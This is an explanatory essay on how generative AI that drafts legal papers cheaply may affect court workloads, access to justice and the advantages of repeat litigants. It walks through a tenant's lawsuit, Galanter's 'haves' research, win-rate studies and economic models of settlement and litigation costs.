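# AI-Scaled Litigation and Courts as a Check on Power

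## How a lawsuit works and what it means for courts to check power

AI-scaled litigation is the use of generative AI (software such as ChatGPT or Claude, which writes text on request) to prepare legal papers faster and in larger numbers than people could by hand. These papers include the complaints that open lawsuits, requests to judges, and demands that the other side hand over documents. The software's users include law firms, companies, governments and people without lawyers.

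Courts are one of the few places where a private person can make a government or a large company answer for what it did. That depends on judges reading what the parties file, and the number of filings can rise quickly while the number of judges hardly changes from year to year. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share of federal civil suits involving people without lawyers has risen sharply since capable AI models appeared. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, so this section starts with the American lawsuit.

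### One case from complaint to appeal

Suppose a tenant rents an apartment from a company that owns several thousand. Mold spreads through the bedroom, the company ignores her repair requests, and when she moves out it keeps her deposit. She wants $8,000 from the company.

A dispute like this normally goes to a state court. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, federal courts hear a civil case only if it raises a question of federal or constitutional law, involves the U.S. government, or is a dispute between residents of different states over more than $75,000. The stages of a lawsuit are similar in both systems. The details below describe federal courts because a single set of rules covers all 94 federal trial courts, known as district courts.

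The tenant begins with a complaint, which states what happened, why the law entitles her to a remedy, and what remedy she wants. She must also have it formally delivered to the company. A lawyer can do this work for her, or she can conduct the case herself as a pro se litigant, a right Congress has protected in federal court since 1789. The federal filing fee rose from $405 to $411 on December 1, 2026, under an inflation adjustment in the Judicial Conference's *Miscellaneous Fee Schedules*. The old fee was about double the median fee in state courts, according to Shah and Levy. A court can let someone who can't afford the fee file without paying it first.

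A judge has little work to do at this point when a lawyer files the complaint, but often has more when the litigant is pro se (without a lawyer). Federal judges check pro se complaints for frivolous claims, and a 1972 Supreme Court decision requires them to read the complaints charitably and overlook technical defects.

The company now has 21 days to respond. It can answer the complaint point by point or first file a motion to dismiss. A motion is a request that the judge decide something, and the other side usually has to reply to it. In its motion, the company might argue that the tenant chose the wrong court, that she delivered the papers incorrectly, or that the conduct she describes, even if it happened, broke no law. Its lawyers have probably argued the same points against other tenants and can reuse the text. Legal scholars would call the company a repeat player, because it is often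 in court and plans across many cases, and the tenant a one-shot litigant, because she cares only about this case.

The judge must now read the complaint, the motion, the tenant's response and perhaps the company's reply, look up the cases both sides cite, and write a decision. Federal judges ask whether the facts in the complaint make the claim plausible. Most state courts ask only whether the complaint tells the other side what the dispute is about, so this stage takes their judges less time.

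If a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can grant the plaintiff a win, called a default judgment. Tenants sued by their landlords often lose this way, while landlords seldom do. In Los Angeles County in 2023, more than half of tenants in eviction cases filed no answer and about a third of cases ended in default, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*. Nearly 92 percent of the landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14 percent of the tenants. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025) lists time, cost, confusion about the process and the lack of a lawyer as reasons people fail to appear. Default judgments are especially valuable to bulk filers, the companies and law firms that bring large numbers of near-identical claims, because an uncontested case takes them almost no work.

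If the tenant's case survives the motion to dismiss, discovery begins. Each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The tenant wants the company's repair records and internal emails, and the company wants her photographs, medical bills and messages to friends about the mold. Each side searches for and hands over its own material, generally at its own expense. The judge reads none of it unless they disagree about what one side must produce, which leads to more motions.

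After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The judge can grant it if no factual dispute needs a trial and the law clearly favors one side. These requests involve some of the heaviest reading in a case because the parties attach their evidence to their arguments.

Most cases never reach a jury because the parties settle or a judge ends the case on a motion. Settlement saves everyone money, but it often keeps the terms and the evidence from the public. A company can settle this tenant's claim by paying her $5,000 and admitting nothing, and the next tenant with mold may never hear of it. If the case goes to trial, a jury of six to twelve people decides whether her account is more likely true than not, and its verdict must be unanimous. The median wait from filing to a civil trial was 33.7 months in the year to June 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S.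 District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. District courts completed about 15 trials per judgeship that year, counting criminal trials.

The loser can appeal. Appeals judges, usually in panels of three, read the written arguments and the trial record and look for legal errors. They do not hear the witnesses again. An appeal requires more legal work and a docketing fee, which rose from $600 to $665 this month. Even so, people without lawyers (pro se litigants) brought half of the 41,824 appeals to the regional federal appeals courts in fiscal 2025, according to U.S. Courts.

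The court's clerk makes a docket entry for each event in the case, such as a motion, a response, an order or a hearing date. Shah and Levy treat every docket entry as a claim on the court's time. This is a reasonable rough measure, although a request for an extra week takes minutes and a summary judgment motion can take days.

### Who pays for the lawyers

Under the American rule, each side in a lawsuit generally pays its own lawyers, whether it wins or loses. The U.S. Supreme Court restated the rule in 2021. A tenant who spends $5,000 on a lawyer to win $8,000 keeps $3,000. Lawyers in injury cases often work for a share of the winnings, but a third of $8,000 is too little to cover a lawyer's work on a contested lawsuit. Many people with claims of this size therefore go without a lawyer or drop the matter.

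England and many other countries use a loser-pays rule, under which the losing side pays much of the winner's legal bill. The difference affects who sues. Suppose the tenant has a 60 percent chance (*p*) of winning her $8,000 (*V*), her own costs are *c*, and the company will spend $10,000 (*d*) on its defense. Under the American rule, her suit is worth *pV − c* on average. Under a full loser-pays rule, it is worth *pV − (1 − p)(c + d)*, because she pays both bills if she loses and neither if she wins.

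| The tenant's own costs | Average gain, American rule | Average gain, loser pays |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (a lawyer) | −$200 | −$1,200 |
| $500 (cheap drafting and a filing fee) | $4,300 | $600 |

At lawyers' prices, the suit would lose her money on average under both rules. If her own costs fall to $500, it becomes attractive under the American rule but only marginally so under loser-pays, where she would still owe the company's legal costs if she lost. A very strong claim does better under loser-pays. With a 90 percent chance of winning and a $5,000 lawyer, she gains $5,700 on average under that rule and $2,200 under the American rule. The numbers are invented, and real systems are milder. English courts, for example, usually award only part of the winner's costs and exempt most small claims. Still, the example suggests that cheap drafting will bring in more doubtful suits where each side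 pays its own way, because the plaintiff's own costs were the main deterrent.

The American rule also burdens defendants, because someone who defeats a baseless claim usually still has to pay a lawyer. In a SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, the plaintiff exploits this by suing a critic to impose the cost of a defense, with little interest in winning. Judges can impose sanctions, such as fines or an order to pay the other side's fees, for misconduct like submitting a fabricated citation (a reference to a nonexistent case or quotation, usually invented by an AI model). They can also declare someone who repeatedly sues or files abusively a vexatious litigant, and issue a pre-filing order that bars the person from filing without a judge's permission.

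Congress has made exceptions to the American rule. The most important one for suits against government, enacted in 1976, lets courts award a reasonable lawyer's fee to the "prevailing party" in some civil rights cases. The Supreme Court narrowed it in February 2025 in *Lackey v. Stinnie*. Virginia drivers had won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that made the state reinstate their suspended licenses. The legislature then repealed the law behind the suspensions, and the trial court dismissed the case because nothing was left to decide. An appeals court sided with the drivers when they sought their fees, but the Supreme Court reversed, as SCOTUSblog recounts. The decision went against the unanimous view of the federal appeals courts, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment *Civil Rights Attorney’s Fees Awards Act of 1976* (2025). Stanford Law School's *The Supreme Court’s Decision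 in Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) explains that it applies even where the injunction gave the plaintiffs concrete, irreversible relief. A government that expects to lose can now avoid paying the plaintiffs' legal fees by changing its policy late in the case.

### Why the number of judges is fixed in the short run

Congress decides how many federal judges there are, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recommendation for New U.S. Circuit and District Court Judgeships* (2025) explains. It last passed a comprehensive judgeship law in 1990 and has created no new district judgeship since 2003. That is the longest period without a new one since the district courts began in 1789, according to the *JUDGES Act*, a bill to add more. The figures below come from U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—Civil Cases Filed, Terminated, and Pending* and, for 2026, from the caseload profile.

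| Year ending | District judgeships | Civil filings | Civil filings per judgeship |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1990 | 575 | 217,879 | 379 |
| September 2005 | 678 | 253,273 | 374 |
| September 2015 | 677 | 279,036 | 412 |
| September 2025 | 677 | 303,563 | 448 |
| June 2026 | 677 | 359,059 | 530 |

AI does not explain most of the jump in the last row. Among the largest categories of civil case, the fastest growing is habeas corpus petitions from immigration detainees, who ask a judge to rule on whether the government may hold them. TRAC's *Civil Filings for March 2026* reports that these petitions rose more than 8,500 percent from a year earlier. Totals can mislead in other years too. Civil filings reached 470,581 in fiscal 2020, but Shah and Levy note that a single district in Florida received about 196,000 pro se filings that year in one mass event.

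Some of the 677 judgeships are vacant. Vacancies averaged about 75 in the year to June 2022 and about 22 in the year to June 2026. Filling those seats gave the courts the equivalent of about 53 more judges without any new law, but too few seats are now vacant to repeat that gain. Courts can also pass work to law clerks and to magistrate judges, whom the district judges appoint.

In March 2025 the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body, asked Congress for 69 more district judgeships and two on the courts of appeals. According to U.S. Courts' *The Courts and Congress*, a similar plan, the JUDGES Act, passed both houses in 2024 and would have created 66 district judgeships over ten years, but President Biden vetoed it that December. Members of the House reintroduced it in 2025. In June 2026 the Federal Bar Association (2026) reported no developments on judgeship legislation.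 Even if all 66 judges started immediately, there would be about 483 civil filings per judgeship at the current rate, more than in 2025.

State courts receive about 20 million civil cases a year, some 66 for every federal one, and in an estimated 75 percent of them at least one party has no lawyer. Counting traffic, criminal and family matters, the total is about 66 million, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Courts Play a Key Role in American Life* (2024). Most of the measurements concern federal courts because their records are much easier to study, but most people who sue a landlord or face a debt collector do so in state court. Preliminary figures from about 20 states suggest that state courts are under strain as well. The National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* reports that civil filings are growing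 and that clearance rates, the number of cases courts close for each one that comes in, have begun to fall.

### What an effective check requires

Courts check the power of a government or a company when a person it has wronged can get into court, a judge gives the claim real attention and rules in time to matter, and the losing side obeys. When all three conditions hold, much of the benefit comes without a lawsuit, because a landlord that expects to lose in court has a reason to fix mold before a tenant sues.

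Access to the courts requires more than permission to file. A tenant has to know that she has a claim, put it in a form that survives a motion to dismiss, and meet the deadlines. Access also includes being able to defend oneself, so a high rate of default judgments against tenants counts as a failure of access even though nothing barred them from appearing in court.

How soon a court must rule depends on the harm. A tenant can wait a year to get her deposit back, but not to get back into her home after the landlord locks her out. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order, which lasts up to 14 days, before the other side has heard of the case. One official measure of delay is the number of motions that have waited more than six months for a ruling. The district courts had 9,593 such motions in March 2026, up 2.7 percent in half a year, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S.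 District Courts—Total Matters Pending*. Speed alone is weak evidence that courts are working well, since a judge can clear a backlog by reading less.

Obedience is the hardest to measure because court statistics cover filings and rulings but seldom what happens afterwards. If a company doesn't pay, the tenant must return to court to collect. Judges can punish defiance of an order as contempt, with fines or jail, but they rely on other officials to carry out the punishment. This is a problem when the losing party is the government those officials work for.

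The check erodes when one of these conditions measurably fails: more people with sound claims never get a hearing, courts decide more slowly or less carefully, or losing parties ignore more orders. A rise in filings alone is not erosion, because it may mean that people with good claims who used to give up are now bringing them.

Cheap legal work could give more people access to the courts but leave judges less attention for each case. The tenant can now draft a passable complaint in an evening, and the company can draft its motion to dismiss just as quickly, but the judge still has to read both. A judge who worked 2,000 hours a year only on civil cases would have a little under four hours for each of the 530 filings per judgeship in 2026. If filings rose by half, that would fall to two and a half hours. Many cases need far less time because they settle early or raise a routine point, which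 leaves more time for contested cases.

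## Why experienced, well-funded parties win more often

Cheap drafting will put the tenant with the moldy bedroom on equal terms with her landlord only if the price of legal writing is all that separates them. Research on who wins in court points to several other differences. Much of it tests a 1974 argument by the law professor Marc Galanter, whose paper *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* sorted parties by how often they go to court rather than by wealth.

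### Galanter's argument

Galanter's typical repeat player has little at stake in any one case and enough money to pursue its long-run interests. The typical one-shot litigant has a claim that is either very large for her, such as a serious injury, or so small that enforcing it costs more than it is worth. Most repeat players are richer than their opponents, but some are not. For example, a homeless man whom the police keep arresting for drunkenness is often in court but gains almost nothing from the experience.

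A repeat player's advantages start before any dispute. A landlord, for example, writes the lease, sets the deposit and decides what records to keep, and after a few lawsuits it knows which clauses and records matter. The tenant signs the lease she is given and probably keeps no records until something goes wrong.

When a tenant sues a landlord company over deposit deductions, the company benefits from expertise and economies of scale. Its lawyers may need twenty hours to write their first brief on the subject but only one hour to adapt it for the fortieth case. Galanter quotes a study of suits that car dealers brought against manufacturers, in which the manufacturers' lawyers polished the same brief in case after case. They could also change the manufacturer's record-keeping to prepare for the next suit, while a dealer's lawyer usually started from scratch.

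Regular users also get to know the court's staff. In one court that Galanter describes, the clerk scheduled cases so that one or two of the heaviest users, all creditors, appeared each day. This evened out the clerk's workload and saved the creditors trips to court. An observer saw no other favoritism, but noticed that the clerk was more receptive to the creditor's account of a dispute, because he knew the creditor but not the debtor.

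A party with many cases can take more risk on each one because its wins and losses average out. Suppose 100 tenants sue the same company, and each has an even chance of winning $8,000. Ignoring legal costs, the company can expect to pay about $400,000 in total. Each tenant might reasonably accept $3,000 to avoid the risk of getting nothing, and if all of them do, the company saves $100,000. The company can also build a reputation for refusing to settle, which makes its threats believable. Galanter notes that a person who will never deal with the company again has one advantage, because she can fight without fear of reprisal and may do well if she seems angry enough to spend more than the case is worth.

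His most influential point is that experienced, well-funded parties can shape the law by choosing which cases to settle. A settlement normally binds only the people who sign it, while a published court decision can become a precedent that guides later judges. The landlord can therefore settle with the tenant who has dated photographs and a doctor's letter, and go to the appeals court against the tenant who never reported the mold. In the car dealer study, a manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000 because it wanted a favorable rule for the future, while the dealers mostly wanted money. Over the years, even judges acting in good faith will build the law from cases that one side helped to choose.

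Repeat players can also lobby for favorable rules, and they are better at telling which rules will change anything in practice. A landlord, for example, can accept a new tenants' right if each tenant would have to sue to enforce it.

This sorting of cases can undermine even a law written to protect the weaker party. The Family and Medical Leave Act, for example, gives many American workers a right to unpaid leave. A worker with a strong claim may enforce that right through a settlement, which produces no judicial opinion. Weaker claims go on to a judge, and the early opinions influence how later judges read the statute. Settling may be sensible for each worker, but it leaves later workers with less favorable case law.

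Student loans are a more recent example. Borrowers can discharge them in bankruptcy only by proving "undue hardship." Creditors have settled the cases they expected to lose and fought the ones they expected to win, so the published decisions made the standard look harder to meet than it was. *Bridging the Student Loan Bankruptcy Gap* (Iuliano, 2026) describes a widespread belief among lawyers and journalists that these debts are practically permanent. The belief has some basis, since Congress has repeatedly made the loans harder to discharge. But it also leads many bankruptcy lawyers to quote very high fees for these cases, which keeps more borrowers from trying.

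In 2022 the Department of Justice changed how it evaluates and litigates student loan bankruptcy cases, while the statute stayed the same. Borrowers' success rate then rose to 87 percent, according to *Student Loan Bankruptcy Success Rates*, the law firm Tate Esq's summary of research on the subject. If that figure is right, the main obstacle for many borrowers had been the government's litigation policy.

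### What the records of decided cases show

Galanter offered conjectures and drew on scattered studies. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues, 1987) tested part of his theory on 5,904 decisions by 16 state supreme courts. The researchers drew 18 cases from each court for every fifth year between 1870 and 1970. Court opinions seldom mention the parties' wealth, so they ranked parties by type. They assumed, for instance, that a landlord is stronger than a tenant and a city stronger than a small business.

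Appeals courts uphold most of the decisions they review, so a party that mostly defends earlier victories will have a high win rate whatever its resources. Wheeler and colleagues corrected for this by calculating each type of party's net advantage, which is the percentage of its own appeals that it won minus the percentage that its opponents won when they appealed against it. City and state governments won 48.2 percent of their appeals and lost 36.4 percent of the appeals against them, a net advantage of 11.8 points.

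Stronger parties had an average net advantage of 5.2 points over weaker ones, which the researchers called rather small. Business organizations had a net advantage of only 1.8 points over individuals. The gap widened to 9.3 points in disputes between landlords and tenants, creditors and debtors, and employers and workers, where the parties' roles made it clearer who was stronger.

The gaps are much larger in the federal appeals courts. A 1992 study by Songer and Sheehan covered published and unpublished 1986 decisions from three of the twelve regional circuits. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (1999), by Songer, Sheehan and Haire, extended the work to a random sample of published decisions from every circuit between 1925 and 1988.

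| Net advantage, in percentage points | State supreme courts, 1870–1970 | Federal appeals, three circuits, 1986 | Federal appeals, all circuits, 1925–1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | −1.5 | −18.2 | −12.6 |
| Businesses | +3.1 (organizations only) | +1.6 | −2.8 |
| State and local governments | +11.8 (city and state only) | +29.9 | +15.6 |
| Federal government | not covered | +45.1 | +25.6 |

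In direct contests over the longer period, businesses had a net advantage of 6.3 points over individuals, and the federal government had one of 34.5 points. Criminal cases inflate the government's figure because convicted defendants often appeal with little to lose, but its advantage was still 26.7 points in civil cases alone. Stronger parties also kept their advantage after Songer and colleagues controlled for criminal cases and for the political party of the presidents who had appointed the judges.

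They also checked whether their categories matched litigants' experience in court. None of the individuals in a sample of 30 cases from 1988 had appeared in these courts during the previous five years, while 24 of 50 sampled businesses had. The business category therefore mixes repeat players with firms that had no recent experience in these courts, which may be one reason businesses' advantage over individuals looks modest.

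In some courts, experienced, well-funded parties do not win more often. A study of 36 years of U.S. Supreme Court decisions, summarized by Songer and colleagues, found little evidence that resources or experience decided who won. Results followed the justices' ideology more closely, and poor individuals even had a net advantage over state governments. In the Philippine Supreme Court, individuals did better than businesses or governments. Brace and Hall's *"Haves" Versus "Have Nots" in State Supreme Courts* examined all 6,750 state supreme court decisions of 1996 and found that a court's circumstances strongly shaped the results in cases between unequal parties.

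These are all appeals courts, which most people never reach. For trial courts, Galanter cites a study of 7,900 civil cases in three cities. Businesses and governments brought almost six in ten and won more often than individual plaintiffs did. That difference is hard to interpret, because a lender suing over an unpaid loan often has a signed contract and a record of missed payments, and would win most such cases even against an equally experienced opponent.

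### Why win rates can mislead

A win rate covers only the cases that a court decided, and the parties determine which cases get that far. Suppose 100 tenants sue a landlord. Forty have clear proof, forty have almost none, and twenty have evidence that could persuade a judge either way. If both sides know how strong each case is, the landlord pays the first forty, the second forty give up, and the judge decides the remaining twenty. Tenants win ten of those, so their win rate is 50 percent. Including the forty the landlord paid without a ruling, 50 tenants receive money.

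Now suppose the courts start requiring written proof of every repair request. Twenty of the strong claims become uncertain, and the twenty uncertain ones become hopeless. The judge again decides twenty close cases, and tenants again win ten. The win rate is still 50 percent, even though the law has turned sharply against tenants and only 30 of them now receive money.

Priest and Klein developed this idea in 1984. They predicted that win rates would tend toward 50 percent under restrictive assumptions, including that both sides know equally much about the case. *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate* (Lahav and Siegelman, 2019) reviews later theory, which allows almost any win rate, depending on what each side knows and how they bargain. If half of the 100 tenants have winning claims but only the landlord can tell which, the landlord might settle 40 of those 50 and fight the rest. Tenants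 would then win 10 of 60 decided cases, or 17 percent, even though half of the original 100 had winning claims.

The small advantages in the state supreme courts are weak evidence that resources hardly matter. Wheeler and colleagues excluded appeals that the parties settled or dropped, and by the time a case reaches a state supreme court, the weaker party has often found a competent lawyer or given up. A high win rate for a large company is equally weak evidence of bias, because the company may have settled with every opponent who had a good case.

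### How much a lawyer adds

Wealthy parties usually have good lawyers, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lawyer from the effect of the money using ordinary court records. In Mitchell Levy's 2018 study of federal district courts, plaintiffs without lawyers lost about 96 percent of the cases that ended in a judgment for one side. When both sides had lawyers, plaintiffs won about half. Part of that gap exists because lawyers turn away people with weak claims, some of whom then sue on their own. Tate Esq's student loan figures have the same problem. They show a success rate of 91 percent for borrowers with lawyers and 61 percent for those without.

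Studies of appeals suggest that lawyers account for some of the repeat player's success. Songer and Bowie, combining statistics on federal appeals with interviews of more than 60 appeals judges, found that repeat players hire better lawyers and that these lawyers contribute independently to the results. According to *Attorney Expertise, Litigant Success, and Judicial Decisionmaking*, judges were more likely to side with the plaintiff when the defendant's lawyer did not specialize in the relevant law. The paper interprets this as evidence that lawyers need a minimum level of expertise. Spending far more than it takes to reach that level may add little benefit. Samaha and Heise, in *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal*, found that large law firms and large teams of lawyers did no better than others in otherwise similar cases.

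Randomized trials give stronger evidence, since chance decides who is offered a lawyer. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), Greiner and Pattanayak studied 207 people in Massachusetts who were appealing over unemployment benefits. A random draw determined which of them were offered free representation by the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a respected clinic run by law students. The offer did not improve the chance of winning by a statistically significant amount, and it delayed the decision. *Iatrogenic Legal Assistance* (2011), a commentary on a draft of the study, concluded that the offers had hurt claimants.

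That conclusion is stronger than the trial supports. Greiner and Pattanayak measured the effect of an offer from one clinic, and people who got no offer could find help elsewhere. With 207 cases, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit. One likely reason for the null result is that the judges in these hearings question claimants themselves, so a person who can describe how she lost her job may not need someone to present her case. Greiner and Pattanayak warn against reading too much or too little into this result.

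A randomized trial with tenants facing eviction produced a very different result. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), followed 129 tenants in a Massachusetts district court. Almost all of them attended a session where they learned how eviction cases work and got help filling out their answers and requests for evidence. A randomly chosen group was then offered full representation. About two-thirds of that group kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. In cases mainly about money, the group offered lawyers gained an average of 9.4 months' rent in payments or waivers, compared with 1.9 months' for the rest. Lahav and Siegelman compare the two trials and describe the benefit of a lawyer as "highly contextual."

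The result matters for AI because the less successful tenants had already received help with their paperwork. Tenants with full representation also had someone to choose the arguments, negotiate with the landlord's lawyer and appear in court. The legal aid organization had sought out tenants it thought a lawyer could help, so the result may not apply to every eviction.

Another trial took place in the Massachusetts Housing Court, a specialist court that mainly hears evictions. About 60 percent of its cases concerned unpaid rent, according to a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials. The trial compared full representation with limited help on parts of the case and found no statistically detectable advantage for full representation. Specialist judges may need less prompting from a tenant's lawyer, or the limited help may have been good enough, but the trial cannot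 distinguish between these explanations.

### The fall in plaintiffs' win rates since 1985

Lahav and Siegelman found that plaintiffs won almost 70 percent of the federal civil cases that ended in a judgment in the third quarter of 1985, and about 30 percent in 2017. Most of the drop came in the first ten years. If the rate had stayed at its peak, plaintiffs would have won roughly 570,000 more cases.

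Many plaintiffs are governments and companies, so a fall in the plaintiffs' win rate doesn't necessarily mean that ordinary people are losing more often. In 1985 more than a quarter of these judgments came from government suits to recover overpaid veterans' benefits, and the government won nearly all of them. Congress created a separate tribunal for veterans' appeals in 1988, and the overall win rate fell because by 1994 these suits had almost vanished from the district courts.

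To separate such shifts from changes within each type of case, Lahav and Siegelman built an index like the ones economists use for inflation. For case type *i*, let *w* be the win rate and *n* the number of judgments, with 0 marking the base period and *t* a later one. The index is:

*W(t) = Σ w(i,t) √[n(i,0) n(i,t)] ÷ Σ w(i,0) √[n(i,0) n(i,t)]*

The index uses the same weights in its numerator and denominator, so it changes only when win rates within case types change. It fell by about 20 percent. Applied to the original win rate of 70 percent, that is a drop of 14 points, or 40 percent of the total drop of about 35 points between 1985 and 2016. The changing mix of cases accounts for the other 60 percent. Of the 28 largest case types, only three had a higher win rate in 2016 than in 1985.

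The remaining 14 points have no agreed explanation. Plaintiffs may have started filing weaker cases, but total filings were falling at the time, and lawyers who work for a share of the winnings would normally become choosier after a few years of losses. Defendants may have grown more willing to fight, but that should have raised the share of cases decided by courts, and the share fell.

Selective settlement is a somewhat better explanation. If defendants became better at spotting the cases they would lose, they would have settled those and left plaintiffs' weaker cases for judges. Settlement became steadily more common from 1980 to 2016, but plaintiffs' win rate dropped mainly between 1985 and 1995.

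Other scholars attribute the fall in plaintiffs' win rates to judges' politics. The share of sitting district judges appointed by Democratic presidents peaked in 1981 and began to rise again in 1992, which roughly matches the timing of the decline if decisions lag behind appointments. But win rates also fell in copyright and other areas where the plaintiffs are often businesses, and a judge who favors business should help those plaintiffs. New procedural rules are another possible cause. In 1986 the Supreme Court made it easier for defendants to seek summary judgment, but such motions were already increasing. *Can the Priest-Klein Model Explain the Falling Plaintiff Win Rate?*, an undergraduate thesis by Lindquist (2019), tested judges' ideology together with the consolidation of related suits before one judge and found that neither explained much of the decline.

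The change in who was suing whom is the most relevant to Galanter's theory. The win rate fell most for plaintiffs suing the federal government and hardly changed when the government was the plaintiff. Plaintiffs in Social Security cases won 63 percent of judgments in 1984 and about 10 percent by 1996, before recovering to about 35 percent. These cases are too few to explain the overall decline. The court data do not record whether other plaintiffs were individuals or organizations, so it remains possible that more of the later plaintiffs were individuals suing institutions.

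The courts' data did not track pro se status until 1995, when most of the fall was over, so they can't show whether a surge in people without lawyers caused it. In *(Un)Changing Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court*, Gough and Taylor Poppe looked at all civil filings from 1999 onward and found no evidence of a dramatic rise in pro se litigation. The recent increase that Shah and Levy measured therefore follows a fairly stable period.

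### Which advantages cheap drafting could remove

AI drafting reduces the advantage repeat players get from low start-up costs. A tenant can now get a usable complaint, a list of deadlines and a reply to a standard motion without paying for a lawyer's first twenty hours of research. If lawyers' skill matters mostly up to a threshold, as some of the appeals research suggests, software that brings her up to it could help her a lot. The gains should be largest where a form or a missed deadline decides the case, or where she would otherwise lose by default, and smaller in hearings where the judge already draws out the facts.

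The eviction trial is a reason for caution, because many tenants who got help with forms did much worse than tenants who had a lawyer. Software can suggest a settlement figure or draft questions for a witness, but the tenant still has to recognize bad advice, negotiate under pressure and answer the judge in court.

Sharing information could also erode the advantage that experienced parties get from secret settlements. Galanter conceded that settlements lose some of their secrecy when plaintiffs' lawyers tell each other what cases are worth, as they did in car accident cases. Tenants could similarly pool complaints, court records and settlement offers, and AI could make that material much easier to search. Confidentiality clauses would limit what they could share.

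Experienced, well-funded parties would keep other advantages even if legal writing were free. A large landlord, for example, would still write the lease and control the repair records. It could spread its risk over a hundred cases and wait two years for a trial, while the tenant needs her deposit for the next apartment. It could also settle cases that might set a bad precedent for it and appeal those that might set a good one. A single tenant has little reason to refuse $5,000 today for the sake of a precedent that would help strangers. A tenants' union or a public-interest law firm might refuse the money because it expects to return to court on behalf of other tenants.

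## Who gains when legal work becomes cheap

Cheap drafting affects which disputes reach court and who wins them. Economists have a simple model for each question, and a few invented numbers can show how the models work.

### Which suits become worth filing

As with the tenant's $8,000 claim, a suit under the American rule makes money on average if *pV* exceeds the plaintiff's own costs, *c*. A 10 percent chance of winning $20,000 is worth $2,000 on average, so a plaintiff who paid a lawyer $5,000 to pursue it would expect to lose money. If software drafts her papers and she pays only the $411 federal filing fee, she gains $1,589 on average. She also spends her own time, but she may value it at much less than a lawyer's.

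She should sue only if her chance of winning is at least her costs divided by the award, *c ÷ V*. That threshold falls from 25 percent when she pays a lawyer to about 2 percent when she pays only the filing fee. Cheap drafting therefore brings in weak claims for large sums and strong claims for small ones, such as a $1,500 deposit that a landlord has no good reason to keep. Shah and Levy's account of the rise in pro se filings starts from the same decision about whether to sue.

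Companies also forgo claims that are too small to be worth suing over. Arbel notes in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* that firms that buy old consumer debts rarely sue for less than $500, or often $1,000, because of the trouble of going to court. Markovic (2025) warns in *Equal Justice and Generative AI* that wealthy and powerful parties could use AI against low- and middle-income people in cases where hiring a lawyer is now impractical. A landlord who writes off $300 of unpaid rent today might sue for it once preparing the court papers costs almost nothing.

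A plaintiff can even profit from a claim she would never take to trial. In 1985, David Rosenberg and Steven Shavell explained how such nuisance suits work. Suppose a plaintiff pays $411 to file a baseless claim for $20,000, and the company needs $3,000 of legal work to defeat it. If the company ignores her, it loses $20,000 by default. If it fights, she drops the case, but by then it has spent the $3,000. Settling for $2,500 costs the company less than either.

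AI weakens this threat when the defense is mostly paperwork. A company that can answer the complaint for $300 will pay her at most $300 to settle, which doesn't cover her filing fee. The threat remains serious when the defendant has to search years of email, or when it is a small shop that still pays a lawyer the old price.

Lucian Bebchuk showed in 1996 that a weak claim becomes more threatening when its costs come in stages. If the claim worth $2,000 on average requires three rounds of work, and each round costs each side $2,500, the plaintiff would never pay for the last round. The company knows this and offers nothing. If AI cuts each side's cost to $1,000 a round, the whole case would still cost her $3,000, more than the claim is worth. But once she reached the last round, she would spend $1,000 to get $2,000 on average, so the company would have a reason to settle. If they split the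 savings from settling evenly, it would pay her $2,000. That prospect makes the second round worth paying for, and then the first, so the company may as well pay her $2,000 at the start.

Thompson (2024) points out in *AI and the law* that cheaper litigation also gives the parties less reason to settle. Suppose a plaintiff thinks she has a 60 percent chance of winning $20,000, while the company puts her chance at 40 percent. She values the case at $12,000 and the company values it at $8,000, a difference of $4,000. If going to court would cost each of them $5,000, settling saves them $10,000 in total, which more than covers the difference. If it would cost each of them $1,000, settling saves only $2,000, which is too little to cover the difference, so they go to court.

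Thompson expects this effect to increase litigation over accidents, where the parties usually have no contract. The forecast for contract disputes is less certain, because AI also helps lawyers write contracts that settle more questions in advance.

### The fight as a contest

The second model asks who wins once both sides are in court. It assumes that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the pages the judge receives. Side 1 has a stake of *V₁* and pays *c₁* per page, and side 2 has *V₂* and *c₂*. If side 1 writes *x₁* pages and side 2 writes *x₂*, side 1 can expect:

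*V₁x₁ ÷ (x₁ + x₂) − c₁x₁*

Side 1 keeps writing until another page costs as much as it adds, which happens when *V₁x₂ ÷ (x₁ + x₂)² = c₁*. The same condition holds for side 2 with the numbers swapped. Dividing one condition by the other gives each side's share of the pages, and so side 1's chance of winning:

*(V₁/c₁) ÷ (V₁/c₁ + V₂/c₂)*

The total number of pages is *1 ÷ (c₁/V₁ + c₂/V₂)*. Suppose a tenant and her landlord company are fighting over a $1,200 deposit.

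| Tenant's cost per page | Company's cost per page | Tenant's chance of winning | Pages for the judge | Each side spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2 | 1 in 6 | 100 | $167 |
| $5 | $1 | 1 in 6 | 200 | $167 |
| $1 | $1 | 1 in 2 | 600 | $300 |
| $5 | $0.20 | about 4% | 231 | $44 |

When the cost per page halves for both sides, neither side gains. Each still spends $167 but buys twice as many pages, so the only change is that the judge has twice as much to read. In *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect something like this by default. They argue that results often depend on which side does better work, so both sides use higher productivity to produce more.

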